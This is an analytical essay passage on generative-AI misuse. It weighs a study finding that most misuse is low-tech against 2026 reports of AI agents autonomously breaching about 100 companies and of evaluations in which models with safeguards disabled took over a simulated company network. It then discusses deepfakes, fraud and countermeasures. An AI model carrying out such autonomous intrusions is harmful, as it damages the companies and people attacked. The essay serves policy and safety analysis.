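Evidence from outside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites from 25 September 2026 and left them to run on their own. The agents broke into about 100 companies within weeks, including the tractor maker Deere. Researchers who discovered the campaign told Reuters that the AI had cost about $5,000, or $50 for each company breached. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common because models had become better at coding and at using other software.

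### Does "low-tech" still fit?

Everyday fraud and impersonation dominate the press-based databases and the FBI's AI-related complaints, much as they did in 2024. The cyberattack records conflict with this pattern mainly because they now include seven or eight attacks a month run at least partly by AI, a kind absent from the 2024 reports. Both sets of records can be accurate. Seventy-nine operations are few beside 22,364 complaints, but one operation can hit a hundred companies, and no source counts the two kinds of misuse in the same unit.

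If "low-tech" describes the skill a user needs, then an AI-run attack can qualify. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice relied on software for the sound engineering skills he lacked, and a novice who tells an agent to break into a list of websites relies on it in much the same way. But the software can now do harder work. Anthropic's investigators now say that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In 2024, it was reasonable to expect that an unskilled person would produce a scam or a fake picture, and that a serious network intrusion had an expert behind it.

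Their own cases support this only in part. They describe a politically motivated hacker and several criminals who ran campaigns against many victims, which they think would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. But another case involves Russian spies who had custom-built tools and were not beginners. Forlini does not report how skilled the hacker behind the September attacks was. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, examined traces of attackers' AI use and found that novices could create malicious tools, but with limited success, while experts got far more out of the same technology. For now, AI seems to make both groups more capable without making them equal.

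The DeepMind study's main statistic, the share of cases classed as exploitation, could stay near 88% even if AI-run intrusions became common, because a break-in by an AI agent counts as exploitation unless the hacker also defeats the model's safeguards.

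## What the finding implies for guarding against misuse

The finding that most misuse is low-tech seems to imply that AI companies and governments should put most of their safety effort into everyday abuse, such as scams, fake nudes and political forgeries. One reason to do so is that these harms already have victims. Another is that they happen often enough for researchers to measure whether a countermeasure reduces them, which isn't possible for a disaster that has never happened.

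Marchal and colleagues write that fears of sophisticated attacks have dominated public discussion, and they hope their findings will bring safety testing closer to the threats people face. They don't say how to divide effort between common and rare misuse, and their counts alone aren't enough to decide this.

### Frequency and severity

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, so a rare kind of misuse can carry more risk than a common one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted scams cost 10,000 people $5,000 each every year, or $50 million in total, and that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. The expected cost of the grid attack is $100 million a year, twice that of the scams. But in 99 years out of 100, a count of news reports would include many scams and no grid attack.

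The example doesn't show that rare attacks deserve more attention, because the result depends on the probability assumed. If the chance of the grid attack were 0.1%, its expected cost would fall to $10 million, a fifth of the cost of the scams. Nobody knows the real probability well, and news reports from a 14-month period provide little evidence about it. Where to spend money also depends on how much harm each extra dollar of protection would prevent, which could be very little even for a large risk.

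If a kind of misuse is absent from the dataset, that gives some information about how common it is. If it makes up a share *p* of all cases, the chance that 191 randomly drawn cases include none of it is (1 − *p*)^191, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%. So if a random sample of 191 cases contained no examples, a researcher could say with 95% confidence that the true share was below about 1.6%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives almost the same answer.

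Even a 1.6% share would come to about 800 incidents if people had misused generative AI 50,000 times in the period (another invented number). A few of those incidents could matter more than all the rest.

But news coverage and the researchers' search terms shaped the sample, so it was not random and the bound does not hold. If a covert kind of misuse were only a tenth as likely as other kinds to reach the dataset, its share could be as high as about 14% by the same calculation. Actual underreporting could be higher or lower than this. The study's tally has no entries for surveillance, for example, and people who spy on others seldom make it public.

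### What newer models can do

The cases also come from reports published in 2023 and early 2024, when models were much weaker. If a kind of attack is missing from them, that may be because nobody wanted to carry it out or because nobody could. Only the first explanation gives much reassurance about later models.

AI systems have improved quickly at computer hacking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government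 research organisation.

AISI then built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers had not planted a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems and worked out how without human help. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

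The conditions mostly favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which users of the public versions would have to get past first. The network ran automated protection software, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to the break-in, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and ran entirely on company premises, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. But Zorz notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could all have improved the results.

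The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that widely used chatbots produced information that could help someone plan a physical attack.

Tests like these show what a model can do when someone is determined to make it succeed, but not how often people try. A criminal who could use AI to break into a company may still prefer to send a fake invoice, because he knows how to do it and it works. AISI also did not measure how much the models it tested would help human attackers, including skilled hackers. Still, its results weaken the case for expecting serious intrusions to stay rare because they were rare in the 2024 study's sample. That rarity was never strong evidence about the future, and models' lack of ability now explains much less of it. The AI-run attacks reported since 2025 show that some people are willing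 to try.

### How much harm AI adds

Common misuse can also attract too much attention, because its importance depends on how much harm AI adds beyond what the same people could have done without it.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were chatbots' mistakes, and others were parodies or openly artificial campaign material. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read to voters.

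The other 39 cases, including four financial scams, were deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to produce without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The fake Biden robocall fits their estimate, since a human impersonator might have cost little more than the $150 recording. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an educational organisation, which found that "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated content in its count of misinformation about the 2024 US election.

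Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the supply of false material was never the main constraint. Someone who makes a fake must still get it in front of people, and the people most likely to believe it are those who already agree with its message. More fakes therefore compete for the same small audience. They concede that this reasoning may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where voters already get plenty of political messages.

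The cost estimates are limited because they price each fake separately. Using AI saves little for someone who needs one recording, but far more for someone who needs thousands of different messages or conversations with thousands of people. A database of individual fakes will not capture that difference well.

Marchal and colleagues accept that impersonation, forgery and fake personas are much older than generative AI, but write that the technology "has altered the costs and incentives associated with information manipulation" and drawn in a wider range of people, including some with little technical background. The study's data can't test this claim because they cover only cases that involved AI, with no earlier or AI-free group for comparison. In a later blog post, Marchal and Xu acknowledge that the study made no direct comparison with older methods such as image editing, and that anecdotal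 evidence suggests those methods remain more common. They also soften the claim, writing that AI tools "may alter" costs and incentives.

Experiments on persuasion fit somewhere between these positions. In one experiment summarised by Bengio and colleagues, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda raised it by 23. AI of that quality would help a propagandist who is short of writers, but it wouldn't give him a more persuasive message. On social media, only about 1% of content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated, although that figure must miss fakes that nobody recognised.

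Kapoor and Narayanan set sexual imagery apart as a real danger. A political fake has to reach voters and persuade them, so making fakes easier to make may change nothing. But a sexual image can hurt the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Making a convincing one used to take editing skill, or the money to hire someone who had it. A teenager with a "nudify" app needs neither, and probably would not have paid an editor a few hundred dollars to make such an image of a classmate. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. The true figure could be higher, because people don't always know that such images exist.

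Fraud is harder to judge. In one study in the same review, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, but nobody knows how many victims would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call. The case for putting everyday abuse first is therefore strongest for sexual imagery, plausible for fraud and weakest for political fakes, even though opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the DeepMind study.

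### Which remedies suit which misuse

Scams and political fakes work by deceiving people, so one defense is to prepare their targets. Marchal and colleagues suggest prebunking, or warning people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it. Jigsaw, where two of the six authors worked, makes prebunking videos. Marchal and Xu say Jigsaw has shown that such campaigns can improve resistance to misinformation at scale. They also recommend campaigns to teach the public about generative AI.

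Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that general AI education protects people from manipulation, and report that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived. Prebunking may work better because it can teach people to recognise the manipulation tactic rather than the fake media. An employee who has learned to distrust secret, urgent payment requests, and to call the supposed sender back on a known number, doesn't need to notice that the face on the screen is fake.

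Labels require less effort from the audience, but they often depend on creators to disclose what they have done. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic material that they have meaningfully altered or generated, and Google has a similar rule for election advertisements. Scammers have a strong incentive to ignore such rules, though honest campaigns may comply. In principle, automatic marking avoids this problem. Google is developing SynthID, a tool that makes AI-generated material easier to identify, and has joined the group behind Content Credentials, a tamper-resistant record of a file's creation and edits.

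Marchal and colleagues call watermarks and detection tools "far from panaceas", and later evidence supports this view. Skilled users can remove watermarks, especially with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Even visible warnings may not help much. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels raised participants' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

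None of these measures does much for the victim of a fake nude, and none would stop an AI agent from breaking into a network. Limiting what the software will do makes more sense in these cases. Developers can remove sexual content from image models' training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an emerging and effective way to make such images harder to produce. The low-tech finding is encouraging here, because a safeguard that an expert could soon get around may still stop a schoolchild.

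That advantage disappears if someone with more skill removes the obstacle and sells the result, as the makers of "nudify" apps do. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so they have to impose any limits before releasing it. After that, the apps are probably an easier target than the models they run on.

Limits on capabilities also affect legitimate users. A ban on voice cloning would have prevented the candidate with laryngitis from using a cloned voice, and a model that refuses every question about hacking is less useful to people who defend networks. Marchal and colleagues therefore reserve such restrictions for cases where the risk of misuse is high and other measures are not enough. That rule is sensible, but applying it requires judging how severe the harm could be, which their frequency counts don't measure. When a dangerous ability also has legitimate uses, developers can limit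 it to vetted users instead of withholding it from everyone.

### Guarding against both

Efforts to prevent everyday and severe misuse compete for money and staff, but less than people assume when they argue for putting everyday abuse first. Banks can check unusual payments, and schools can deal with pupils who share fake nudes, without taking resources from a laboratory that tests its next model for hacking ability. The efforts compete more inside an AI company, where one safety team may have to choose between them.

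Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, two of the DeepMind study's six authors, had earlier co-written a paper on severe risks, which the study cites. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers must test whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking or strong manipulation, and whether the models tend to use them for harm. The results should then inform decisions about training, release and security. This approach looks for dangerous capabilities before anyone has misused them, while the 2024 study examined misuse already reported in the news. It is reasonable to want both, as Marchal and Gabriel evidently did.

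Over 100 experts contributed to Bengio and colleagues' report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Its chapter on malicious use covers scams and sexual imagery alongside influence campaigns, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The chapter doesn't rank these risks or recommend particular policies, but it identifies different gaps in the evidence. For scams and sexual imagery, the harm is well documented but good figures on its extent are scarce, partly because embarrassed victims don't report it. For biological weapons, it is uncertain whether AI would help a novice enough to matter, given the materials and practical work involved.

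The report calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Several AI companies faced a similar problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.
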